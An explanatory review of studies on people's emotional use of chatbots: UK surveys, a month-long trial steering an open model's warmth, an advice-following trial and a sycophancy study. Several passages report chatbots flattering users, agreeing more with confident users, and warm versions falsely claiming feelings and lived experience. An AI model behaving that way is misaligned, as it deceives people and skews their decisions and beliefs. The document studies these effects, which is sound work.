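The two surveys' results probably differ mainly because their questions counted different people. AISI counted only those who had first reported using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. Someone who had argued with a simulated Napoleon could truthfully have answered "Never" to that, and then told the Oxford researchers that he had used an AI companion. Some respondents may also have counted ChatGPT as a companion because they used it like one. Use may have grown in the months between the surveys, and the Oxford question covered a person's whole life while AISI's covered a year, but both surveys used Prolific,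 and a tenfold rise in a few months seems very unlikely.

Among the Oxford companion users, 31% had used a companion only once or twice, but about 44% (roughly 9% of the full sample) used one at least weekly. People who only briefly tried a companion therefore don't account for the whole gap.

The choice of question also affects who appears to be at risk. Among regular chatbot users, Enock and Margetts found that men had 32% lower odds than women of seeking personal and emotional support, but 51% higher odds of using chatbots for role-play and character-based conversation. AISI's question combines several kinds of use, so it would tend to obscure this difference. Older users, however, had lower odds of every use that Enock and Margetts's survey covered. The odds of seeking support were 26% lower with each additional decade of age, a somewhat steeper decline than in AISI's data.

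### People, messages and headlines

Companies describe emotional use as rare, and Axios reports that the firms behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini say this about companion-like relationships with their products. This need not contradict the surveys. Someone who sends a chatbot a thousand messages a year about spreadsheets and five about a divorce counts as an emotional user in AISI's survey, but adds only five emotional messages to a company's records. A third of users could confide in a chatbot at some point even if 99% of all messages were about other things.

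In the Oxford survey, 64% of regular users used chatbots "very often" for practical tasks, more than five times the share who used them that often for personal support. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, also found in 2026 that work, study and general information-seeking were the most common uses, as Enock and Margetts note. Neither result fits a 2025 Harvard Business Review study, cited by the Bennett School, that ranked companionship, therapy and daily life guidance as the top three uses of generative AI, ahead of productivity tasks.

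The charity Mental Health UK announced in November 2025 that "over one in three" people were using chatbots for mental health support. The similarity to AISI's figure is only weak evidence that AISI's figure is accurate, because mental health support is a narrower purpose than companionship or social interaction. If the two surveys had drawn on similar people and used similar thresholds, the charity's figure should have been lower.

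### Use, dependence and change over time

The survey measured how often people used AI for emotional support, not whether they wanted to stop, enjoyed it less than before or felt worse without it. Even the 4% who used it daily may have done so just because they liked it. The survey therefore doesn't support the AI Security Institute's decision to present the 33% under the heading "Emotional dependence", or its description of the finding in the executive summary as an early sign of "emotional impact on users".

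The survey's entry questionnaire included standard scales for loneliness, depression, anxiety and wellbeing. Researchers could use these to check whether people who used AI for emotional support were lonelier than others, but the survey cannot show whether chatbots had made them lonelier or harmed them in other ways.

The survey didn't include children, although AISI had named young people among the groups it worried about most. The Oxford survey left them out too. The age pattern among adults suggests that use could be higher among teenagers, and Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teens use AI companions. That figure isn't comparable with the 33%, because it comes from a different country and questionnaire.

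These surveys also can't show whether emotional use is rising. AISI's 2024 poll on human-like chatbots covered only opinions, so it provides no earlier figure for comparison. Enock and Margetts surveyed people only once, although they describe users on their report's web page as "increasingly turning" to AI for personal support. An increase is plausible given how quickly chatbots have spread. To measure it, researchers would have to ask the same question at least twice, using similarly recruited samples. The Oxford researchers have made this easier by publishing their full questionnaire and anonymised data as a baseline.

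## The four-week trial of AI that seeks a relationship

After filling in the survey, the 2,028 participants signed up for four weeks of conversations with an AI whose warmth the researchers controlled. People who got a warm version found it more engaging at first, felt sadder when the conversations ended and said they were more likely to look for AI companionship in future. But after a month their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who got a cold version. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as an early sign that AI built for immediate appeal can create a demand that it does not satisfy. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner changes how attached people feel to it, but the evidence that this attachment is dependence is much weaker, because it rests largely on one question about sadness.

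The researchers posted the paper as a preprint on 1 December 2025 and later revised it. The revision slightly changed several estimates but not the main results.

### A dial for warmth

In this trial, relationship-seeking behaviour meant humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived experience, growing self-disclosure and signs of personal interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector because they wanted to vary the amount of this behaviour in small steps and change as little else as possible.

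A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it chooses the next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer. If h stands for the activations and v for the vector, the next layer receives:

h + λv

The number λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At λ = 0 the model behaves as normal, at λ = 1 they add one full copy, and at λ = −1 they subtract one. Kirk and colleagues used five settings: −1 (cold and formal), −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (very warm). The model was Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024. They needed an open model because outsiders cannot change the activations inside a product like ChatGPT.

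To find v, the researchers had three language models write about 5,500 test cases, each with a warm reply and a cold reply to the same message. They then trained the vector on these pairs. At each step the training procedure picked a direction d, either +1 or −1, at random and adjusted v to reduce this quantity:

−log σ(dβ[R(warm) − R(cold)])

R(reply) is the logarithm of the factor by which a reply's probability changes when the procedure adds dv to the activations. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model may stray from the original. The quantity falls if adding v favours the warm reply when d is +1, or if subtracting v favours the cold reply when d is −1, so training produces a single vector that works in both directions.

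### Why a prompt would not do

Kirk and colleagues compared their vector with a simpler method, giving GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet written instructions on how warm or cold to be. Both methods used the same number of levels of warmth, and another model graded the replies on a ten-point scale. Each unit of λ raised the warmth score by 2.39 points, compared with 1.83 points for the equivalent step in Claude's instructions and 0.78 for GPT-4o's. Steering made the replies slightly less coherent, by about 0.2 points.

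A bigger problem with prompts is that users can undo them. Someone assigned to a cold chatbot might type "talk to me like we're close friends", and the experiment would be spoiled if the chatbot obeyed. In simulated conversations, requests to be less friendly cut the warmth of the prompted models by about four points, which erased most of the treatment. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points. However, the researchers ran that test at λ = ±1.5, stronger than any setting in the trial, so the milder versions may have been easier to override. The unsteered Llama model was about as easy to override as the prompted ones. For this reason, the main comparisons are between the two warm versions and the two cold ones, without λ = 0.

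Whether steering generally beats prompting is disputed. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological steering of large language models*, found that one form of steering outperformed prompting in 11 of 14 models, contrary to earlier reports, and that combining the two worked better still. They also found that steering one personality trait shifted others in unexpected ways. Similarly, as Kirk and colleagues increased their model's warmth, it also became more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Its average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trial therefore cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

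### Checking the dose on 297 people

The researchers first ran a calibration study with 297 participants, because the warmth grades given by a model might not match what people notice. Each person read three ready-made conversations, one each from the default model, a colder version and a warmer version, and then chatted freely with a version chosen at random. They rated each conversation on scales such as cold to warm, robot-like to human-like and tool to friend, and also rated the replies for clarity and coherence. In a separate task, they ranked sets of four replies from most to least relationship-seeking.

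Perceived warmth rose roughly linearly with λ. Replies stayed coherent between −1 and 1 but showed signs of trouble at ±1.5, so the researchers dropped those settings. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics also held up within the narrower range. Garbled replies are therefore an unlikely explanation for the later finding that participants liked the warmest version less than the moderately warm one.

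### Who talked to which AI

The studies ran from April to June 2025. In the main trial, people had short conversations with an AI on weekdays. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five levels of warmth, to emotional or political topics, and to an AI with or without memory of past conversations.

People in the emotional group chose from 25 topics on health, careers and relationships. People in the political group chose from 25 current issues, such as NHS reform, and the AI had instructions to argue for the proposal. For the group with memory, GPT-4o wrote summaries of earlier conversations that the AI could use. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although 84% of the people who had it noticed it.

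Of the 2,028 people who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. Drop-out did not differ noticeably between the groups. That is reassuring, because if many people had abandoned the cold AI, its ratings would have come mostly from people who liked it.

A separate study also randomly assigned 1,506 people from the same pool to a version of the AI, but for a single session of 30 to 40 minutes. About 1,300 of them answered a follow-up survey five weeks later. Kirk and colleagues used this group to see which effects depended on repeated contact.

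### Liking: the gap narrowed from both sides

After each conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. Over the month, people with warm versions rated their AI 7.4 points more likeable than people with cold versions did (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 9.5) and 5.4 points more engaging (3.4 to 7.5). Both groups rated their AI about equally helpful, with a difference of 0.2 points (−1.9 to 2.3).

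The warm AI's lead in engagement shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 points by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as habituation, the fading of pleasure with repetition, but about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold AI. Ratings of the warm AI fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold AI rose by 0.19 points per session, or slightly more in total.

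On the day the preprint appeared, Gausen (2025), who works at the AI Security Institute, told AI safety researchers in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that "liking decreases while wanting increases". This is true on average for the warm AI, but liking fell only slightly on a 100-point scale, and the warm AI still scored higher at the end of the month.

Companies often train chatbots on people's preferences between replies in short, isolated conversations. In this trial, the advantage of warmth was almost three times as large in the first session as at the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues argue that training on first impressions therefore pushes models towards more warmth than people will want later. Training on later preferences would reduce that push but not remove it, because users still preferred the warm versions on day 20.

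Participants found the moderately warm version of the AI (λ = 0.5) the most appealing, and ratings fell at λ = 1. Attachment and the wish for future companionship also peaked at moderate warmth. The researchers point out that this pattern is unlike that of a drug, since in most addictions a bigger dose deepens the dependence. They compare it to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at robots that look almost human. An AI that claims to have had a difficult childhood may strike people as lying.

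### Attachment and the wish for more

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with statements about their AI. The main one, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", measured what Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Other statements covered feeling understood, being comfortable sharing personal thoughts, wanting to talk to the AI between sessions, and acting on its advice.

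People with a warm AI scored 6.04 points higher on separation distress than people with a cold one. They also scored 10.3 points higher on feeling understood, and between 2 and 3 points higher on reliance and self-disclosure. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the AI's manner very probably caused these differences. Average scores across all participants for sadness, feeling understood and reliance were moderate, between about 42 and 50 out of 100, so the typical person did not quite agree with the statements.

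Sadness rose by 1.92 points a week over the month. It rose with every version of the AI, including the cold ones, but faster with the warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good, which is a reason for caution about the word "growing". A steady rise would suggest that each week of contact deepened the bond, but a jump at the end may mostly reflect a change in what the question meant, since the AI would be back on Monday after each of the first three Fridays but not after the last.

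Talking about personal matters raised reliance by 8.6 points (6.4 to 10.9) compared with talking about politics, but had no clear effect on sadness (1.9 points, −0.5 to 4.3). Part of the difference in reliance comes from the questions used to measure it, because someone who has spent a week discussing a bad back has more chances to act on the AI's advice than someone who has spent it discussing environmental regulation.

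At the end of the month, participants rated how likely they were to seek out AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in future. The warm AI raised this rating by 5.83 points (3.2 to 8.5), after adjusting for participants' initial answers, and emotional topics raised it by 7.4 points (4.4 to 10.4). A single session with a warm AI had no detectable effect on the rating a month later. Participants only said they were more likely to seek AI companionship, and the trial ended before anyone could check whether they did, so Gausen's description of them as having "actually sought more AI companionship" goes beyond the data.

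Participants who were heavy AI users before the trial reported 11 points more sadness than those who had rarely or never used AI. People with poorer social health at the start found the AI slightly less engaging but were keener on AI companionship afterwards. In 104 tests, Kirk and colleagues found no group that reacted more strongly to the combination of warmth and emotional topics in particular. Heavy users were more attached to whichever AI they got. Some groups may still be especially vulnerable, because a trial needs far more people to detect differences between subgroups than to detect an overall effect.

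### Saying goodbye

Self-reports can reflect what people think researchers want to hear, so the trial ended with a test of behaviour. After the last survey, participants learned that the servers would shut down, and they could either leave at once or stay to say goodbye to their AI. Staying took extra time for no extra pay.

About 44% stayed. On average, they had reported 66 points of sadness, against 36 for those who left, which suggests that the sadness question measured something real.

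A goodbye could be simple politeness, since people also say "please" and "thank you" to machines they have no attachment to. Kirk and colleagues answer this objection by comparing the month-long trial with the single-session study, in which 28% of participants said goodbye. They write that participants in the month-long trial were "twice as likely" to do so. That figure is an odds ratio (2.02, with an interval from 1.74 to 2.33), and the proportion who said goodbye was about 1.6 times as high. Participants were also not randomly assigned to the two studies, so those who signed up for 20 sessions may have been fonder of chatbots from the start than those who signed up for one.

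In the month-long trial, where people were randomly assigned a version of the AI, the goodbyes are weaker evidence of attachment. Moderately warm versions got the most goodbyes, but so many people also said goodbye to the coldest version that the overall difference between warm and cold was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that those people were curious how such a stiff machine would handle a farewell. This fits with the finding that 16% felt worse about the coldest AI after saying goodbye, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. But if curiosity explains many of the goodbyes to the cold AI, it probably explains some of the goodbyes to the warm one too.

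### "Liking", "wanting" and the four profiles

Research on addiction distinguishes the pleasure a person gets from something ("liking") from the drive to have it again ("wanting"). The two normally go together, but wanting can occur without liking, as when someone keeps picking up their phone without enjoying it. In severe addictions, wanting can persist long after the pleasure has gone and despite serious harm.

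Kirk and colleagues looked for this separation in individuals. They estimated each participant's trend in liking from the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was, and their trend in wanting from the weekly answers about sadness. They then sorted people into four behavioural profiles. These are the shares in the first version of the paper.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
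| **Wanting rose** | 44.8% | 23.4% |
| **Wanting did not rise** | 12.7% | 19.1% |

The researchers worry about one profile, people who wanted the AI more while liking it less. The revised paper puts this profile at 23.0%. Kirk and colleagues describe these people as showing signals of "dependency formation".

A share of this size is not alarming in itself. In the table, wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two trends had been unrelated, 29% of participants would still have landed in the top right cell. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The profiles also appear to depend on the direction of each trend, not its size. Suppose a woman's sadness score stayed at 40 for three weeks and rose to 50 on the last Friday, while her rating of the AI slipped from 72 to 70. She would count as forming a dependency, although most people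 would say she had enjoyed the conversations and was a bit sorry they were over.

A comparison between the randomly assigned groups is more informative, because noise of this kind should affect all of them. In the revised paper, the odds ratio for the worrying profile is 1.28 with warm versions compared with cold ones. Kirk and colleagues convert this into one extra case for every 23 people exposed, a measure epidemiologists call the "number needed to harm". The first version of the paper had 1.32 and one in 20.

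One extra case in 23 people is a difference of 1/23, or about 4.3 percentage points. The starting rate must therefore be one at which multiplying the odds by 1.28 adds about 4.3 points. At 21%, the odds are 0.21/0.79 = 0.266. Multiplying them by 1.28 gives 0.340, which corresponds to a rate of about 25%. So the warm AI raised the share from roughly 21% to roughly 25%. The overall figure of 23.0% is halfway between the two, as expected.

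The difference is small in terms of people. If the 1,996 participants who had at least one conversation were spread evenly over the five versions, about 800 had a warm AI and 800 a cold one, and the warm AI accounts for about 35 additional cases. For groups of that size, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 8.5 percentage points, or from about one extra case in 400 people to one in 12. Kirk and colleagues used a one-sided test, which tests only for an increase and so reaches statistical significance more easily. They also compared the size of the gap between each person's two trends and found a clearer difference between companion-like conditions and the rest.

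The effect looks larger for people who had both a warm AI and emotional topics, the combination closest to a real AI companion. The first version of the paper reports one extra case for every 12 of these people, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold AI. Either way, the "harm" in "number needed to harm" means fitting the profile, and nobody established that people who fit it were worse off.

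### Emotional and social health

At the end of the month, participants repeated the mental health, loneliness and social contact scales from the entry questionnaire. The researchers combined these into one score for emotional health and one for social health, measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores vary.

The warm AI had no measurable effect on either score. The difference from the cold AI was −0.02 SD for emotional health (−0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 SD for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). These intervals make a large average effect in either direction unlikely, at least for ten minutes a day over four weeks. People with a warm AI felt a little better straight after each conversation, by 2.9 points out of 100 (1.7 to 4.1), but this improvement also faded over the month.

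People who talked about personal matters ended the trial with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who talked about politics. That gap would move an average person from the 50th to about the 48th percentile, a change too small for anyone to notice in their own life. The first version of the paper put the gap at 0.09 SD (0.02 to 0.17).

This does not show that confiding in an AI made people feel worse. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed personal matters had about the same emotional health, and those who discussed politics had slightly better emotional health (by 0.09 SD in the revised paper, down from 0.16). Kirk and colleagues therefore describe an "opportunity cost" rather than direct harm. But it is hard to see why discussing politics with a chatbot for a month would improve emotional health, and because the single-session group was recruited separately, the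 difference may come from who signed up. The gap between topics also has a simpler possible explanation, which is that people who have spent 20 days reviewing their health, job and marriage may report more worries on a questionnaire, whether they did this with an AI, a friend or a diary. The trial had no group that discussed personal matters with anyone other than an AI.

### Friend, tool or conscious being

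One of the warm AI's largest effects was on how people saw it. It moved them 14.5 points (11.7 to 17.3) towards friend on a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", although the average participant still saw it as a tool. People's views of the AI formed within the first week and then hardly changed.

The trial also changed participants' beliefs about AI in general. After a month with a warm version, people were 11 points more inclined to say AI assistants seem conscious, and 4.9 points more inclined to say they really are conscious or have feelings. Most remained sceptical. In the single-session study, the warm AI had no such effect a month later.

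These results are less surprising given that the warm AI was designed to simulate emotion and claim lived experience. Participants spent a month with a chatbot that kept implying it had an inner life, and some came to believe it a little. The effect may be specific to those claims, in which case a developer could avoid it by building a friendly chatbot that doesn't pretend to have feelings. The trial cannot test this because it varied everything together. It is also unknown whether the new beliefs lasted, since the researchers asked about consciousness only at the end. All participants then received reading material on human relationships with AI and on the debate about AI consciousness.

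### How warm are ordinary chatbots?

The results matter more if real products resemble the versions that had the strongest effects. Kirk and colleagues therefore gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. GPT-4.1 scored each reply for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (0.69 to 1.20).

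The researchers scored their own steered model the same way, which let them convert the scores into doses. The median model released in 2025 was equivalent to λ = 0.28 (0.27 in the first version, interval 0.21 to 0.39). They conclude that current models are clustering near λ = 0.5, the dose with the greatest impact.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. A value of 0.28 is about halfway between the tested settings of 0 (the default model) and 0.5 (the moderately warm one). No participant talked to a model at 0.28, so its effects must be estimated from a fitted curve. The equivalence is also between scores for single replies, and two models with the same score could behave differently over a month. The test prompts came from material the researchers wrote to develop the vector. That material includes questions designed to bring out this behaviour, while most everyday requests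 are about things like spreadsheets and recipes.

The upward trend itself is more reliable, because every model faced the same prompts and the same grader. The data end in 2025, and some companies have since changed how their chatbots talk. Kirk and colleagues note that OpenAI now lets users choose between warm and more robotic styles. A single figure for "the median model" therefore describes less of what users experience.

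### What the comparisons leave out

Every participant in the trial talked to an AI, so the random assignment shows the effect of a chatbot being warm rather than cold, but not the effect of having a chatbot at all. The single-session group is the closest to a group without AI, but the researchers acknowledge that comparing the two studies does not support causal conclusions. Participants could presumably also keep using their own chatbots throughout.

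This gap matters because the trial could hardly have detected the effect that Kirk and colleagues favour as an explanation. They suggest that any harm may come less from the conversations than from heavy use crowding out sleep, exercise and other people. All the groups had the same short daily sessions, so a warm AI had little opportunity to take up more of people's time than a cold one, as it might for someone who can talk to a companion for three hours a night.

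A later experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and spent more time with others in person. This supports the crowding-out explanation for AI use in general. However, 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the experiment provides little evidence about AI companions or warmth.

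The participants were adults who had volunteered for a month of chatbot conversations, so the results may not apply to teenagers or to people in a mental health crisis. The researchers say that explicit harm remains possible for vulnerable users. The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, which was already well behind the best models in 2025 and is much further behind now. A more capable model might hold people's interest for longer, so liking would fade less and the gap between liking and wanting would shrink. It might equally create a stronger attachment. The participants were also paid to keep coming back, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether real users would stay with a cold chatbot long enough to grow fond of it.

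### Does sadness at an ending show dependence?

The warm AI's six-point effect on sadness might be no more than the ordinary disappointment of finishing something pleasant. People are often sad when a good television series ends, and sadder if they were fond of the characters, but few would call this dependence. In a closing questionnaire, 93% of participants said they had enjoyed the study. The effect cannot be regret at losing the study's pay, because people with a cold AI lost that too.

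Kirk and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that excitement fades and attachment grows in healthy human relationships too, so falling liking and rising sadness are not worrying on their own. But they argue that people in healthy relationships come to feel better understood, whereas participants felt less understood as the month went on. Their scores for feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warm ones. This is the strongest part of the case, since fondness alone does not easily explain it. Still, over the whole month, people with a warm AI felt far better understood than people with a cold one, and a decline from a high starting point may just mean that they had discovered the limits of an old model.

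Psychologists disagree about whether bonds with AI count as attachment. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that they do, because all four established markers of attachment, including separation distress, appear among users of AI companions. But the distress it describes is a response to lasting absence or loss, and includes grief, depression and longing to have the relationship back, so it is much more severe than sadness rated once on a Friday afternoon. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, a review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not establish either true attachment or a behavioural addiction.

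Even if the bonds are attachments, they may not be dependence. People are attached to their dogs and miss them when they are away, and usually nobody sees this as a problem. Kirk and colleagues say that dependence can emerge when wanting something separates from liking it. But participants in the trial came back because the schedule and the pay required it, and most were still enjoying it. To find out whether any had become dependent, the researchers would have had to check, after the servers shut down, whether the sadness lasted more than a few days and whether participants looked for a replacement they did not much enjoy. Kirk and colleagues call for further research on how the clinical signs of dependence apply to AI.

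## The trial of personal advice, and what other trials found

In July 2025, AI Security Institute researchers asked 2,302 UK adults to spend 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o, then one of the most popular chatbot models. Most of them discussed a personal problem, and about three-quarters of that group later said they had followed the AI's advice. After two to three weeks, the people who had discussed a problem felt no better than those who had talked about a hobby.

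*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) concludes that chatbots are highly influential advisers that bring no lasting psychological benefit. The trial supports the claim about influence better than the claim about lasting benefit, because everyone in it talked to an AI. Other researchers have compared chatbot use with ordinary life and found mixed results.

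### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

The participants came from Prolific and broadly matched the UK census. They filled in questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and social life. They also chose a topic, either health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often felt lonely or thought they had picked the wrong career. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of the conversation.

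In eight of the nine versions, GPT-4o helped with a personal problem. These eight versions differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps the person could take, and whether they included the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth version, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. The control group had 256 people, and the other eight groups had 2,046 combined. About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up.

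### How many people followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, since GPT-4o also made suggestions about hobbies, at a rate of about 0.4 per exchange. The difference is 16 percentage points, with an interval from 10 to 22. (The intervals in this study are Bayesian: given the data and the statistical model, the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside.)

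The researchers did not check whether participants had done what they reported. A man who already meant to exercise more could go for one walk and truthfully say that he had followed the chatbot's advice to exercise more. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may also have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the advice, which suggests that people said "yes" easily, although hobby advice is also easier to follow than advice about a marriage.

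Luettgau and colleagues find the 75.6% rate surprising because earlier research found that people often resist recommendations from algorithms. But the trial had no human adviser to compare with the chatbot. People might follow suggestions from a sister or a GP just as often, so the result does not show that chatbots have unusual influence.

Of the three features the researchers varied, only personal information made a reliable difference, raising the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Products that store months of conversations have far more information about their users than GPT-4o had in this trial, so the effect could be larger outside it. Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to follow the advice, but those are correlations, and these groups may have brought problems that were easier to act on.

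### Serious problems and high stakes

Among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% still followed the advice, the lowest rate at any level of severity. The rate was also above 60% for high-stakes advice. The researchers measured stakes by having another AI model grade how consequential the main suggestion was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people do not adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences, but their data are less clear. People followed advice most often when their problem was moderately serious and less often when it was very serious, which suggests some caution. The estimated effect of higher stakes was also negative, at −0.08, though the interval (−0.17 to 0.01) just includes zero. Most participants brought fairly low-stakes issues and very high stakes were rare, so the trial provides little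 evidence about how people use advice when deciding whether to leave a husband or stop taking a medicine.

A high rate of compliance with advice on serious matters is worrying only to the extent that the advice is bad. If a woman describes chest pains and the chatbot tells her to see a doctor today, she should go.

### How safe the advice was

Little of the advice seems to have been bad. The researchers had doctors, therapists, careers coaches and other professionals grade thousands of examples of AI advice from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful), then trained a small language model on the grades. During the trial, this model checked every reply before the participant saw it. If it flagged a reply as harmful, GPT-4o had to write another.

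The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one such reply. Instructions that stressed safety did not lower the rate.

These figures are reassuring about everyday questions, with some reservations. The manual review covered only flagged replies, so it would have missed any harmful advice that the grader let through. The grader was 96% accurate in testing, but that test compared clearly safe examples with clearly harmful ones and left out the middle grade. The professionals often disagreed, with agreement ranging from 0.11 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples, which makes the grader more consistent but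 leaves out many of the cases where bad advice is hardest to recognise.

A low rate can also affect many people. At the same rate, if ten million people each had one such conversation without a filter, about 96,000 of them would receive a potentially harmful reply.

### Well-being straight afterwards and weeks later

Luettgau and colleagues combined the questionnaires into a single well-being score and measured how it changed from before the conversation. One unit on such a score is usually about one standard deviation.

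| Comparison | Straight after | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice using personal information against hobby chat | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followed the personal advice against did not | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followed the hobby advice against did not | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

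The abstract says that personal advice "temporarily reduced well-being", which makes the result sound worse than it was. The comparison group had just spent 20 minutes talking about something they enjoy, which lifted their mood. Talking about debt or a bad back is unlikely to lift mood as much. By the follow-up, the difference had gone and both groups were roughly back where they started.

People who followed the advice did better than those who didn't, but the difference was at least as large for hobby advice. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow suggestions and feel better.

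The researchers also looked for participants who had got worse, since an average can hide them. Around 6% to 8% of each group crossed a clinical threshold for depression or anxiety or showed a clear worsening of symptoms, with no detectable difference between groups. Because the control group was small, this comparison has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points by a rough calculation, so the trial could easily have missed a rise from 7% to 9%.

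### Why compliance without lasting benefit matters

The main danger of high compliance is that people act on a chatbot's mistakes. If most users act on a suggestion within three weeks, a flaw in a popular model could affect many careers and relationships before anyone traced the effects back to it.

Users may also be poor judges of whether the advice is helping. People who said they had followed it rated its effect on their feelings roughly one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, and the gap was the same whether the advice concerned an illness or a hobby. If people credit a chatbot with improvements that would have happened anyway, their satisfaction is weak evidence that it helps them, and a company that trains its models on that satisfaction will not learn whether they help. The trial of warm chatbots raised a similar worry because users grew more attached without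 any gain in emotional or social health.

However, the lack of lasting benefit is weak evidence that the advice was useless. Suppose that following advice of either kind raised well-being by 0.11. The share of people who followed the advice was only 16 percentage points higher in the personal-advice group than in the control group, so the group's average well-being would be only about 0.02 higher (0.16 × 0.11). That difference is well inside the interval of −0.07 to 0.04, so the trial could not have detected a benefit of this size.

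A broad well-being score is also the wrong way to measure the value of many kinds of advice. Someone who gets a mole checked because a chatbot suggested it may gain years of life but feel no happier that month. Few people would expect 20 minutes with a human careers adviser to affect their sleep three weeks later.

One conversation can't show how reliance develops. The researchers chose a short, structured session with the general population partly for ethical reasons, so they did not study people in crisis or the long private exchanges behind the most alarming reports about chatbots. They also did not test whether people who took the advice returned for more or stopped asking their friends.

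### Phrasing and sycophancy

A chatbot that agrees too readily can give poor advice even when the advice isn't obviously harmful. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it flattered them or seemed to seek their approval during the conversation. They found no clear link between their overall measure of sycophancy and whether people followed the advice.

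Four AISI researchers, two of whom also ran the advice trial's statistics, then tested whether a user's wording makes a model more sycophantic (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026, *Ask Don't Tell*). They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions without clear answers, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They reworded each question as ten statements, which varied in how certain the speaker sounded and whether the claim began with "I" or "the user". Three models answered all 440 questions and statements, and two models graded the answers from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults.

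Models showed almost no sycophancy in response to questions, but scored higher in response to statements by 24 percentage points of the scale, or about 3.6 points out of 15. They were more sycophantic when the speaker was "convinced" of something than when the speaker just stated it, and when the wording was "I believe" rather than "the user believes".

The gap between questions and statements results partly from the test's design, since a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The effect of certainty is more informative, because every statement contained an opinion and only its strength changed.

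Dubois and colleagues also found that models became less sycophantic when they first rephrased the user's statement as a question. This worked better than instructing them not to be sycophantic, and it worked best when a separate model did the rephrasing, so that the model giving the answer was never shown how sure the user was. AISI's April 2026 summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, suggests that users do the same by asking "Is X true?" instead of stating that X is true.

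The remedy is difficult to apply to personal advice because a person who writes "I'm convinced my sister is avoiding me" may want comfort as well as an assessment, and AISI accepts that some validation can be appropriate. The test also used single artificial prompts, not conversations, but there is evidence of sycophancy in real use. Anthropic figures quoted by Willison show sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked its Claude models for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Dubois and colleagues likewise found more sycophancy on relationships and hobbies than on medical matters and mental health. GPT-4o, the model in the advice trial, was the most sycophantic of the three they tested.

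### The French trial: AI against ordinary life

The largest outside experiment compared people who started confiding in an AI with people who carried on as before, which neither AISI trial could do. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with any AI tool they liked. The other half kept to their usual habits, which could include AI.

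*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study of 12,365 people. Those in the group that confided in an AI became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressed feelings, and ate more dinners alone. They found their conversations with the AI pleasant, but spent less time with friends and family.

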